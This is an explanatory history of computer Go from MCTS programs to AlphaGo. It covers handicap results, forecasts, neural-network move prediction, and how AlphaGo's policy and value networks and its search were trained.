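Better move prediction did not necessarily help the rollouts either. Two strong simulated players who both overlook the same defence will consistently misjudge a position, whereas two weaker players' mistakes may cancel out. Silver and Gerald Tesauro therefore proposed simulation balancing, which adjusts the rollout weights until the proportion of wins from a set of positions matches a more reliable estimate. It worked on small boards and in Huang's program Erica. Shotwell (2011) records in *2011 Super Computer Go* that Erica won the full-board gold medal at the 2010 Olympiad. Other programmers found that simulation balancing sometimes made their programs weaker. A rollout rule had to choose a move in about a microsecond,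 which was too little time to run a much more accurate model.

The obstacle was therefore the lack of a learned evaluation function good enough to recognise a safe group of stones, not the idea of combining learned evaluation with search.

### Ranks and handicap games

On the KGS server, the first MCTS programs reached and held low dan ranks in 2009. Grace found that Zen then gained close to one dan a year. It reached 5 dan in 2011, running on 26 cores with 15 seconds per move. Crazy Stone rose more slowly, from 5 dan in January 2012 to 6 dan in March 2014. Pachi was weaker, and Silver and colleagues later put it at 2 dan.

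Games against professionals show a similar slowdown. All those in the table took place on the full board.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 8 or 9 | Won |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 | Won |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | Won |
| July 2010 | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | 6 | Won |
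| July 2010 | Zen | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | 7 | Lost |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 5 | Won by 11 points |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | Won by 20 points |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | Won |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | Won by 2.5 points |

The handicap at which programs could win fell by four or five stones between 2008 and 2012, about one a year, and then stayed at four until 2014. This is a crude measure, because it relies on single games against different opponents and the programs' hardware varied. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) reported that a seven-stone handicap was not enough for programs to beat top professionals in 2009, and attributed this to weaknesses that programmers understood but had not solved. Later in 2014, Crazy Stone played a five-game match without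 a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. It won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match.

On the 9×9 board, where fewer fights can go on at once, programs were much closer to the best humans. Fuego beat Chun-Hsun Chou on that board without a handicap in August 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 article by Müller and two other Fuego researchers, described programs as equal to the best professionals on the small board and to strong amateurs on the large one. It also acknowledged that progress had slowed over the previous few years.

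Few people worked on each of these programs. Grace lists Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi as the work of individuals or pairs, and MoGo and Fuego as the work of university groups. The slowdown therefore shows what a few people could achieve with rollouts and patterns, but it is weak evidence of what a large, well-funded team might have done.

### Forecasts before AlphaGo

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the 2011 trend in program strength and concluded that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years. AlphaGo's wins came very close to that date, but the reasoning held up less well because the trend flattened soon after the forecast. The same method applied in 2014, when programs were still winning with four-stone handicaps, would have given 2018, assuming a gain of one stone a year. Using the pace of the previous two years would have given an even later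 date.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also assumed that programs were improving by one dan a year, but estimated that they would need about a decade to beat the world champion. That implies a gap of ten ranks, which is hard to reconcile with programs' wins over 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap, even though a stone is worth more at the top of the scale.

In May 2014 Coulom told *Wired* that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top professional. Figures available at the time give a similar estimate. Closing a gap of 1,000 Elo points at 100 points per doubling of computing power would take ten doublings, or about 20 years if computers double in speed every two years. If better software contributes as much as better hardware, as Grace roughly estimated for Go, the time falls to ten years. The shrinking gain per doubling would lengthen that time. Ten years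 was a sensible forecast for programs that judged positions by rollouts, but within months neural networks were predicting expert moves far better than the pattern models did.

Other experts expected an earlier result. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of Müller's co-authors, said in IEEE Spectrum that a computer might plausibly beat the top players soon, although ten years earlier he had not expected to live to see it. At a conference in early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted superhuman Go within five years. He was right, but his prediction became public only after AlphaGo's first win, and without his reasoning.

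After the same win, Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled that experts at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Of these predictions, only this one made the date depend on the amount of effort. By then DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was already working on the problem.

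## 1994 to 2014: neural networks learn to choose moves

A neural network that could recognise a safe group would have corrected the errors of rollouts, and researchers had been trying to train one since before MCTS existed. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1994) described networks that judged positions on the 9×9 board. Their training method came from TD-Gammon, a program that had recently come close to the best human players at backgammon, but in Go it produced only weak players. Networks became useful twenty years later, after researchers had given them the easier task of predicting an expert's next move.

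### Self-play in backgammon and Go

TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, in which training corrects each of the network's estimates with the help of the next one. Suppose the network gives a player a 60% chance of winning and, one move later, a 70% chance. The later estimate is usually more accurate because it is closer to the end of the game, so training moves the first one towards 70%. In the simplest version, the change in a weight *w* is

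Δ*w* = *α* (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) ∂*Y*ₜ/∂*w*,

where *Y*ₜ is the estimate at move *t* and *α* is a small constant. The derivative measures how strongly the weight affects the estimate. After the last move, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. Over many games, information about results spreads back to earlier and earlier positions.

Tesauro (1995) reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a backgammon network with 40 hidden units, given no knowledge of strategy, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games against itself. Tesauro then added hand-written features and, by 1992, a two-move search that used the network to evaluate positions. The latest version described in the paper lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

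Schraudolph and colleagues first tried much the same design on Go, with 40 hidden units and about 3,300 weights. The network needed 659,000 games of self-play to overtake Wally, a weak free program. They then built some known properties of Go into a new network. It used convolution, treated a position with the colours swapped as equivalent, and predicted the owner of every point at the end of the game, which gave it 81 results to learn from instead of one. This network had fewer than 500 weights and edged past Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, about 220 times fewer than the first had needed. At the rate random-game speed grew between 1993 and 2003, computers would have taken about 12 years to become 220 times faster.

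Another copy trained against Wally for about 2,000 games and against The Many Faces of Go for 1,000 more. It could then reliably beat Many Faces set to a low playing level.

*The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network* (Enzenberger, 1996) described NeuroGo, which combined self-play with more Go knowledge. It treated each string of stones as one unit and connected these units according to hand-written relations such as adjacency. A lesson such as "a string with two eyes is safe" could therefore apply to strings of any shape. On the 9×9 board, the largest network matched Many Faces at a medium setting after about 4,500 games. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) put NeuroGo at around 13 kyu on the full board, close to the 12 kyu that Many Faces had reached in 1993.

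Slow computers were part of the problem. To choose a move, these programs tried every legal move and ran the network on each resulting position. The full board has about 4.5 times as many points as the small one, so the programs had to evaluate about 4.5 times as many positions, and each position took about 4.5 times as much computation. Choosing a move therefore took about 20 times as much computation, and the games were longer too. Enzenberger warned that experiments on the full board would need large computing resources.

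But backgammon was easier to learn this way than Go. Tesauro pointed out that the dice force a program playing itself to explore many positions, whereas in Go it may repeat a narrow range of games unless the programmer adds random moves. Small changes in a backgammon position usually change the chance of winning only slightly, while a single stone in Go can decide whether a large group lives. Simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are also enough to beat a beginner at backgammon, and they gave the network a good starting point. Tesauro expected such rules to help less in Go, where the value of a stone depends more on the stones around it.

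In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair tested how much TD-Gammon owed to its learning method. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and repeatedly matched it against a slightly altered copy. When the copy won, they moved the network's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences. They concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but had not been essential, and that much of its success came from the nature of backgammon and from training against an opponent that improved at the same pace. TD-Gammon was therefore weak evidence that a network could master Go.

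Even in 2012, few researchers expected a neural network to judge whole positions well. David Silver, later the first author of the AlphaGo paper, still considered an accurate value function for all of Go difficult to construct in *Temporal difference search* (Silver, 2012). He instead retrained a value function during each game, using self-play from the current position.

### Copying experts' moves

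Predicting an expert's next move avoids several of these difficulties. The program runs the network once per position, instead of once per legal move, and gets a probability for every point on the board. Each game record also contains about 180 moves to learn from but only one result.

Records of human games were available in the 1990s. Schraudolph and colleagues wrote that the Internet Go Server, an early site for online play, provided a steady supply in a form that computers could read. They had trouble using these records because human players usually stop once they agree on the winner, which leaves no finished position to score. This isn't a problem for move prediction, because every move in an unfinished game is still a usable example. By 2007, programmers had trained their pattern models on large collections of games.

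Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, review earlier attempts to use neural networks. In 2003 Erik van der Werf and colleagues trained a network that predicted 25% of professional moves and consistently lost to GNU Go. Sutskever and Nair (2008), in *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*, did better with convolutional networks. These typically had one hidden layer of fifteen filters, each covering 7×7 points, and an output layer with a single 5×5 filter. One such network predicted 34.6% of expert moves, about as many as the pattern model in Crazy Stone, and a combination of several networks predicted 36.9%.

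Maddison and colleagues note that the 34.6% network still could not play Go at any reasonable level. One likely reason is that its input included the previous moves as well as the stones on the board. When Sutskever and Nair removed the previous moves from the input, the accuracy of one of their networks fell from 34.6% to 21.8%. Experts often answer near the opponent's last stone, so a network can predict many of their moves by favouring nearby points, without learning much about which moves are good. Favouring nearby points is less useful in a real game, where the previous moves may be mistakes.

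### What changed by 2014

The decisive result came from image recognition. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It had five convolutional layers and 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two consumer GPUs that had sold for about $500 each. The network's five best guesses missed the correct category for 18.9% of the test images, a considerable improvement on earlier methods. In the annual contest on such images, deeper networks then cut the same kind of error from 15.3% in 2012 to 7.0% in 2014.

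Four things had changed since Sutskever and Nair's Go network, and only the first was purely a matter of hardware.

GPUs had become much faster, but using them for neural networks also took the know-how to write efficient convolution programs. Go researchers knew fairly early that GPUs could be used this way. Around 2009, Blair trained a network by self-play and ran it in parallel on a video card (*Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks*).

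Rectified linear units were an advance in know-how, since any computer of the 1990s could have calculated them. A unit in an older network typically passed its total input through a curve such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. Training sends a correction backwards through the layers and multiplies it by the slope of the curve at each one. At an input of 2, the slope of tanh is only 0.07, so after four such layers the correction is about 40,000 times smaller, ignoring the weights, and the lower layers learn very slowly. A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, *x*), whose slope is 1 for any positive input, so the correction does not shrink in this way. The change may not have mattered much for Go, since Clark and Storkey found rectified units only slightly better than tanh.

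Deeper networks take more computation, and researchers had to learn that the extra layers were worth it. Adding layers also widens the area of the board that can influence a prediction. Sutskever and Nair's two layers of filters covered a window of 11×11 points around each move. A network with a 5×5 layer followed by eleven 3×3 layers covers at least 27×27, which includes the whole board for a move at the centre and most of it for a move in a corner.

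The fourth change was the 2012 result, which gave people a reason to try neural networks on Go. Chris Maddison, then a student at the University of Toronto, worked on this as an intern at DeepMind in 2014. *AlphaGo and game-playing*, a set of lecture slides by Grosse, Maddison and colleagues (2020), records the argument Sutskever made at the time. Expert players can pick out a good set of moves in half a second, which is long enough for the brain's visual system to process the board but too short for complex reasoning. Neural networks were by then nearly as good as people at recognising images, so a network should be able to learn to pick out good moves.

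The training methods of 2014 were otherwise fairly plain. Both teams that published Go networks that year used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step. The 1994 paper already included convolution, symmetrical filters and a separate adjustable constant for each point on the board. Between 2008 and 2014, researchers mainly gained evidence that a much bigger network, trained in a familiar way, would be much better.

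### Eight layers on one graphics card

Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained their network on one consumer GPU, a GTX 780, in about four days. It had seven convolutional layers with 32 to 64 filters each, followed by a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. They used two collections, one of 81,000 professional games and one of 86,000 games between strong players on KGS. Each collection gave about 16.5 million positions, and they used most of these for training and the rest for testing.

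The input divided the stones by colour and by whether their string had one, two, or three or more liberties. It also marked the edge of the board and any point where the rules forbid an immediate recapture. Clark and Storkey left out the previous moves because they wanted the network to learn from the position alone.

Reflecting or rotating a Go board doesn't change the game. Training on all eight reflected and rotated versions of each position would have taken almost a month, so Clark and Storkey made the filters symmetrical instead. They tested their additions on a smaller, five-layer network, which took about a day to train and predicted 36.8% of professional moves. Its accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points without the symmetry, 1.1 points without the liberty counts, and 3.3 points without any of the additions.

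Clark and Storkey's eight-layer network predicted 41.1% of the professional moves and 44.4% of the moves on KGS. The best earlier results they knew of were 36.9%, by Sutskever and Nair, and 40.9%, by a pattern model from 2013. The network played whichever move it rated most probable, without any search, and won between 85% and 91% of its games against GNU Go. It won 12% to 14% against Fuego, which had ten seconds per move on two processor threads. Clark and Storkey estimated the network's rank at 4 to 5 kyu.

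Two researchers with one graphics card had therefore beaten every earlier move predictor. They also identified the obvious next step of running such a network on a GPU alongside MCTS to suggest the moves most worth searching. At this stage, both the idea and the necessary budget were within a university's reach.

### Twelve layers on fifty GPUs

Maddison, Sutskever, and Aja Huang and David Silver of DeepMind published their results in the same month, December 2014. Sutskever was by then at Google Brain, another Google research group. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games. The network received each position as 36 grids of numbers, which covered the stones, liberties, possible captures and recent moves. One grid marked ladders, in which one player chases and captures a string by threatening it on every move.

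Nine of the grids gave the rank of the player to move. KGS has more games by low-dan players than by high-dan ones, so a network trained on all of them mostly imitates the weaker players. With the rank as an input, the network could be set to predict the moves of a 9 dan. It won 68% of its games against a fixed opponent when set to 9 dan and 49% when set to 1 dan.

To save time, the team trained copies of each network on 50 GPUs at once and combined their updates. They compared networks of different sizes by accuracy and by results against GNU Go, again without search. The largest network had 630 million connections, a figure that Maddison and colleagues give and that matches a calculation from the filter sizes. The number of connections roughly determines the computation per position.

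| Hidden layers | Filters per layer | Connections (millions) | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 150 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 310 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 520 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 630 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Width contributed at least as much to playing strength as depth, which Maddison and colleagues emphasised. By the Elo formula, increasing the filters in a three-layer network from 16 to 128 added about 660 points, and then increasing the layers from 3 to 12 added about 530 more. Such estimates are rough when one side wins nearly every game. The extra filters multiplied the number of connections by 21, and the extra layers by 4.

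Accuracy predicts playing strength well within this table but poorly between papers. Clark and Storkey's five-layer network predicted slightly fewer expert moves than the smallest network here, yet it won about 70% of its games against GNU Go, while the smallest network won 3.4%. The two teams measured accuracy on different sets of games, and professional moves seem harder to predict. Even so, the gap is so large that Clark and Storkey were probably right that a small network relies too much on the previous moves when it is given them. Giving a large network the previous moves clearly did no great harm.

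Huang, a 6-dan amateur, tried the same prediction task and got 52% of the moves right, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The 12-layer network predicted expert moves about as well as a strong amateur could. It was still a much weaker player than Huang, which is possible because the prediction score doesn't measure how bad the wrong choices are, and one bad enough mistake can lose a game. This weakness matters less in a search program. The expert's move was among the network's ten most probable moves 94% of the time, so a program could ignore hundreds of other moves at little risk.

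The bare network won 47% of its games against Pachi running 10,000 rollouts per move, and 46% against MoGo running 100,000. It won only 11% against Pachi and 12.5% against Fuego when they ran 100,000 rollouts. Maddison and colleagues also tested it against the version of Fuego that Clark and Storkey had used, at the same ten seconds per move but on faster processors, and it won 33%. It sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether a large group was alive. Maddison and colleagues considered this kind of global judgement a strength of Monte Carlo search, and expected the two methods to complement each other.

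### The first trial with tree search

Speed was the main difficulty in combining the network with the search. The GPU took 0.15 seconds to evaluate 128 positions, or about 850 per second, while the search ran 47,000 rollouts per second, about 55 for every position evaluated. Maddison and colleagues let the search continue while the GPU worked. As the search added positions to its tree, the program sent them to the GPU in batches. When the network's move probabilities came back, the program used them to favour the more promising moves from those positions.

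With 10,000 rollouts per move, the combined program won 68% of its games against the network alone. With 100,000 rollouts, which took about two seconds per move, it won 87%, a lead of about 330 Elo points.

The opponent in this test was the network without search, so the result measures how much search added to the network, not how much the network added to an existing MCTS program. Pachi and Fuego, at 100,000 rollouts, were about 360 and 340 Elo points stronger than the bare network. If Elo differences add up, the combined program was about as strong as both of them at the same number of rollouts. Its rollouts were very simple, so a better search might have done more with the same network. But joining a deep network to MCTS did not by itself produce a program stronger than existing ones.

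According to Grosse and colleagues, Maddison's results nevertheless led DeepMind to form a large team to combine MCTS with neural networks.

### What a wider network could have done in 2008

The second row of the table is directly relevant to AlphaGo's timing. A network with only three hidden layers predicted 48.0% of expert moves, when the best earlier model had reached about 41%. Some of this improvement came from the detailed inputs, but a network with half as many filters and fewer inputs still reached 43.3%. The area of the board that could influence each prediction was no larger than in Sutskever and Nair's network. The main differences were two more hidden layers and more than eight times as many filters in each layer.

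Clark and Storkey's network had about 160 million connections, nearly the same number as the wide three-layer network, and it trained in four days on a single GPU. Training made ten passes through their data, by which point improvement had almost stopped. The three-layer network should have needed about the same time for the same number of positions. Training it on DeepMind's larger collection, with 28 passes through the data in all, would have taken roughly three weeks on that GPU. If a 2008 GPU was a tenth as fast, the four-day run would have taken 40 days. That would have been slow but possible for a university group, and the game records were available.

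A 40-day run produces only one network, and finding a good design takes many runs, though a researcher can do most of the testing on smaller networks. Researchers in 2008 also had little reason to think that a network twenty times larger would be worth weeks of computing, because a neural network had just matched the pattern models at predicting moves and had failed to play acceptably. The larger network would not have been an impressive player either. It beat GNU Go in 62% of games, and the best MCTS programs of 2008 were already stronger than GNU Go. It would have been valuable for guiding a search, but Maddison and colleagues tried that only with their 12-layer network.

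Hardware was probably not the main limit on choosing moves in the last few years before 2014. A determined group could have trained a much better move predictor by about 2010 if it had known how much the network's size mattered. But none of these networks estimated who was winning. Grosse and colleagues recall that the DeepMind team needed a strong evaluator to improve the search substantially. Playing games to the end with the policy network would have provided one, but it took far too much computation.

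## 2014 to 2015: how DeepMind built AlphaGo

At the end of 2014 DeepMind had a network that chose moves well, but nothing that could quickly judge who was winning. Ten months later it had a program that could beat a professional. To build it, Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players. They then improved a copy of that network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy played 30 million games, from which a value network learned to predict the winner. In a match, a tree search used the value network together with the original policy network.

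### Imitating strong players

The policy network kept the basic design of Maddison's 2014 network but had 192 filters in each layer instead of 128, which roughly doubled the computation per position. Its input grew from 36 grids of numbers to 48. Most of the 48 grids describe facts that ordinary code can work out, such as how many liberties a string has, how many stones a move would capture and whether a move would win a ladder. DeepMind trained the network on 28.4 million of its 29.4 million KGS positions and kept the other million for testing.

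Each training step changed the weights *σ* in the direction that makes the human player's move more probable:

Δ*σ* ∝ ∂ log *p*(*a*|*s*) / ∂*σ*,

where *p*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gives to move *a* in position *s*. Because of the logarithm, raising a move's probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. Training therefore makes its largest corrections where the human chose a move to which the network had given little chance.

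The best version predicted 57.0% of the moves in the test positions. Silver and Hassabis compared this with a previous record of 44%, Clark and Storkey's result, but Maddison's 2014 network had already reached 55.2%. The 57.0% version used 256 filters per layer and averaged its predictions over all eight reflections and rotations of the board, which took more than ten times as long as a single run of the 192-filter network. AlphaGo used the 192-filter network in play, and it predicted 55.4%. That was only 0.2 percentage points better than Maddison's network, so most of the progress in between probably came from other parts of the program.

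DeepMind also needed a fast model to choose moves in rollouts, so it trained a simple pattern model on 8 million positions from another Go server, Tygem. Go programs had used this kind of model since 2007.

### Improving by self-play

A network trained to imitate human players favors popular moves, whether or not they win. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the aim was to beat the best human players, not just mimic them, so DeepMind copied the policy network and trained the copy on the results of its own games.

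In each round the current network played 128 games against an earlier version of itself, picked at random from a pool. DeepMind added a new version to the pool every 500 rounds. DeepMind used a pool because a network that plays only against its latest version can learn strategies that fail against other opponents.

After each game, training adjusted the weights *ρ* for every move the network had made:

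Δ*ρ* ∝ *z* ∂ log *p*(*a*|*s*) / ∂*ρ*,

where *z* is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. This is the imitation formula multiplied by the result, so a loss reverses the direction of the change. A single game is a poor guide, since a player can make 100 good moves and lose through one bad one. Over many games, though, bad moves turn up more often in losses than in wins, and the errors cancel out. Ronald Williams had published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

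After 10,000 rounds, or 1.28 million games, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated humans. It also won 85% of its games without any search against Pachi, which ran 100,000 rollouts per move. Maddison's network had won 11% against Pachi at the same setting.

By the Elo formula, going from 11% to 85% is a gain of about 660 points, while an 80% score against the imitating network is worth only about 240. Better imitation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because accuracy had barely changed. Self-play may have removed gross mistakes that an opponent using search exploits but another network often misses. Elo differences may also not add up well across such different players.

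### Predicting the winner

DeepMind now had a network that played well and could choose a move in a few milliseconds. DeepMind could have estimated the value of a position by having this network finish the game many times and averaging the results, as Abramson had proposed in the 1980s with random players. But running the network for every move of every game would have been far too slow inside a search. DeepMind therefore trained the value network to predict the average directly from the position.

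The value network had nearly the same layers as the policy network, followed by a layer of 256 units and a single output from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). An output of *v* means a winning chance of (1 + *v*)/2, so 0.4 means 70%. One extra input grid showed whether Black was to move, which matters because White receives komi. Training reduced the squared error (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the result of the game.

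DeepMind first used human games from KGS to train a network to predict the winner. The attempt failed, with an average error of 0.19 on the positions used for training but 0.37 on new ones. The collection had about 180 positions from each game, all labelled with the same winner. Successive positions differ by one stone, so a network can lower its training error by recognising a game and recalling who won it, without learning to judge who is ahead. The policy network had less of this problem because each position in a game has its own answer, the next move.

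One remedy is to use only one position from each game, but the KGS collection would then have provided just 160,000 examples, far too few for such a large network. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new games and took one position from each.

1. Pick a random move number between 1 and 450.
2. Let the imitating network play both sides up to that point.
3. Play one move completely at random from the legal moves.
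4. Let the self-play network play both sides to the end.
5. Save the position just after the random move, together with the result.

The random move and the varied openings produced positions that the self-play network would rarely have reached on its own. Because that network made every move after the saved position, the game's result was a fair sample of what the value network had to predict.

After training on these positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. The gap between the two had fallen from 0.18 to 0.008, so the network was no longer memorising games. The drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the earlier test used positions from human games. Humans who are tired or short of time can lose games they were winning, and this alone makes their results harder to predict.

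Silver and colleagues also tested the value network on human games. It was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 fast rollouts, and came close to the accuracy of 100 games played out by the self-play network while using 15,000 times less computation. That factor is about what one would expect, since playing out 100 games of 150 moves would take 15,000 network runs, while the value network runs once.

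In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016) two weeks before the match with Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called the value network the core of the breakthrough. He also thought that 30 million positions were perhaps the first collection large enough for learning an evaluation function. The remedy for memorising was simple enough that a researcher could have thought of it in the 1990s, but it required 30 million games, and those games were useful only because the policy network was already strong. Results from weak players would have had the same fault as rollouts, in which safe groups die.

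### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's search repeats the four steps that MoGo used, with a different rule for selecting moves and a different way of evaluating positions. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* *P* √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the move's average value so far, between −1 and +1, and *P* is its probability according to the policy network. *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *N* is the total for all moves from that position. DeepMind set the constant *c* to 5. The rule is a variant of one that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. UCT tries every move once before trying any move twice, whereas this rule makes the bonus proportional to the network's probability.

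When the search reaches a position at the edge of the tree, known as a leaf, the value network gives an estimate *v* and a fast rollout gives a result *z*. AlphaGo combines them as

*V* = (1 − *λ*)*v* + *λz*.

If *λ* were 0, the program would ignore the rollout, and if *λ* were 1, it would ignore the value network. DeepMind used 0.5, which gives them equal weight.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position, all of them on moves A and B. Move C has a probability of 1%, and each remaining move has a lower probability.

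| Move | Probability *P* | Tries *n* | Average value *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.30 | 36 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The next simulation follows B. At the leaf, the value network estimates 0.30 for the player choosing between these moves, but that player loses the rollout, so *z* is −1. The combined value is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1), or −0.35. This lowers B's average from 0.20 to 0.185. Its bonus shrinks to 0.40, and its score falls to 0.58. A's score is still 0.59, so the next simulation follows A.

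If time ran out now, AlphaGo would play A, which it has tried 64 times, over B, which it has tried 37 times, even though B has the higher average. The number of tries is more reliable than the average, because a few lucky results can inflate an average, while a move gets many tries only if it scores well for much of the search. If B is better, AlphaGo will try it more often, and its count will eventually pass A's.

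Move C will get its first try after a few dozen more simulations. A move with a probability of one in 10,000 would need more than 100,000 simulations if B's average stays at 0.20. The policy network can therefore steer the search away from most of the board without permanently ruling out any move.

DeepMind had two policy networks, one that imitated human players and one trained through self-play. The self-play network was the stronger player, but the search worked better with the imitating network. A search needs several moves to compare, and Silver and colleagues suggested that humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network's games were better training data for the value network, so DeepMind used it to generate those games and not to choose moves in matches.

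The networks were still much slower than the rest of the search. As in Maddison's trial, the search continued while positions waited in a queue for the GPUs. AlphaGo added a position to the tree only after the search had reached it about 40 times, which kept the queue short. The search used quick estimates from a pattern model until the policy network's probabilities were ready.

### What the training took

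Silver and colleagues gave these figures for the main training runs.

| Stage | Amount of training | Time on 50 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human moves | 340 million steps of 16 positions | About three weeks |
| Improving by self-play | 1.28 million games | One day |
| Predicting the winner | 50 million steps of 32 positions | One week |

The total is about 1,450 GPU-days, so one GPU of the same type would have needed about four years, and ten would have needed nearly five months.

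Training one neural network on 50 GPUs requires special software, and DeepMind could use DistBelief, which Google had built to spread training over many machines. Each GPU calculated corrections from its own batch of positions and applied them to a shared set of weights without waiting for the others. Some corrections arrived after other GPUs had changed the weights, and DeepMind discarded any that were more than 100 steps out of date.

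The extra hardware also let DeepMind train on all eight reflections and rotations of each position, which was simpler than building symmetry into the filters, as Clark and Storkey had done to save time.

The table leaves out the 30 million games that supplied the value network's data. Hassabis told an audience at the University of Oxford that the self-play network played these games on Google's cloud service. At the speed of the one-day self-play run, they would have taken 50 GPUs about 23 days. They probably took less, since the network's weights didn't change during these games, but they could still bring the total to 2,000 GPU-days or more. That total excludes the failed runs, including the attempt to learn from human results, and the networks of other sizes that DeepMind trained for comparison.

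This was a lot of computing for a university group in 2015, but the hardware would have cost considerably less than a year's salaries for a dozen specialists. At the price of the consumer cards that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used in 2012, 50 GPUs would have cost about $25,000. Data-centre models cost several times as much, and they also need computers to hold them.

### Old parts and new ones

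Nearly every part of AlphaGo had a precursor in an earlier Go program. The search tree, rollouts and virtual loss came from the MCTS programs. Crazy Stone had used learned move probabilities to guide its search since 2007, and AlphaGo's policy network was a wider version of the 2014 network.

Gelly and Silver had already mixed learned values with rollouts in MoGo, but their learned estimates counted for less as real rollouts accumulated. AlphaGo gave its value network half the weight however long it searched.

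The value network was the main new component, since no earlier program had a learned function that judged full-board positions more accurately than rollouts did. The network's layers were standard by 2015, and DeepMind's contribution was the procedure for training it. DeepMind trained a reasonable player by imitation, made it stronger through self-play, and then used the stronger player to generate enough independent games for the value network to learn from. The search rule and the division of work between CPUs and GPUs were also new in their details.

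In the Oxford lecture, Hassabis contrasted AlphaGo with Deep Blue, whose programmers had written its evaluation rules by hand, and stressed that AlphaGo combined general-purpose methods. That fairly describes how AlphaGo judged positions, but people still built Go knowledge into other parts, such as the input grids for ladders and captures and the types of pattern used in the rollouts.

### From a research question to a team

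David Silver and Aja Huang, whom the Nature paper marks as equal contributors, had both worked on computer Go for years before the project. In *David Silver*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver said that after leaving a games start-up he read the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and asked its co-author Rich Sutton to supervise his PhD on computer Go at the University of Alberta. He then worked on MoGo, RLGO and simulation balancing. Huang had written Erica and studied the blind spots of rollouts.

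Two of the paper's other authors had also published on Go. Ilya Sutskever had trained convolutional networks to predict expert moves in 2008, and Thore Graepel had worked on Microsoft's pattern model in 2006. Together, the four had experience with tree search, rollouts, learned values, pattern models and neural networks for Go. The people who built earlier programs usually knew only one or two of these well.

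Accounts of when the project began differ by about a year. According to Google's account in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025), Silver and Huang started in 2013 and Maddison joined in 2014. But Silver told Hurley that the team spent about two years on AlphaGo before the match with Lee Sedol, which suggests a start in early 2014. *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* (Haikara, 2016) reports that Maddison, in February 2016, also spoke of a small project two years earlier that had since grown to an industrial scale. Silver and Huang may have taken up the problem in 2013 and begun serious work on it only in 2014.

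TrustMeBro's *How an intern helped build the AI that shook the world* (2026) reproduces part of an interview Maddison gave New Scientist for the tenth anniversary of the match. Maddison recalled that Sutskever's argument about what an expert can see in half a second had persuaded him to spend the summer of 2014 at Google Brain, where Sutskever worked. The first network was therefore a joint effort between two research groups that had belonged to the same company for only a few months.

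Google's purchase of DeepMind made this much easier. *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor, 2016) dates it to January 2014, and Fortune puts the price at about $500 million. The year before, Google had hired Sutskever, Krizhevsky and Hinton by buying their small company. DeepMind's Go specialists now had DistBelief, the GPUs to run it on, and colleagues who had trained the best image-recognition network. An independent DeepMind could still have worked with Sutskever, as researchers at different institutions often do, but it would have had to pay for the computing and write the software itself. Facebook (now Meta) had also wanted to buy DeepMind, so DeepMind might well have gained access to large data centres without Google's offer.

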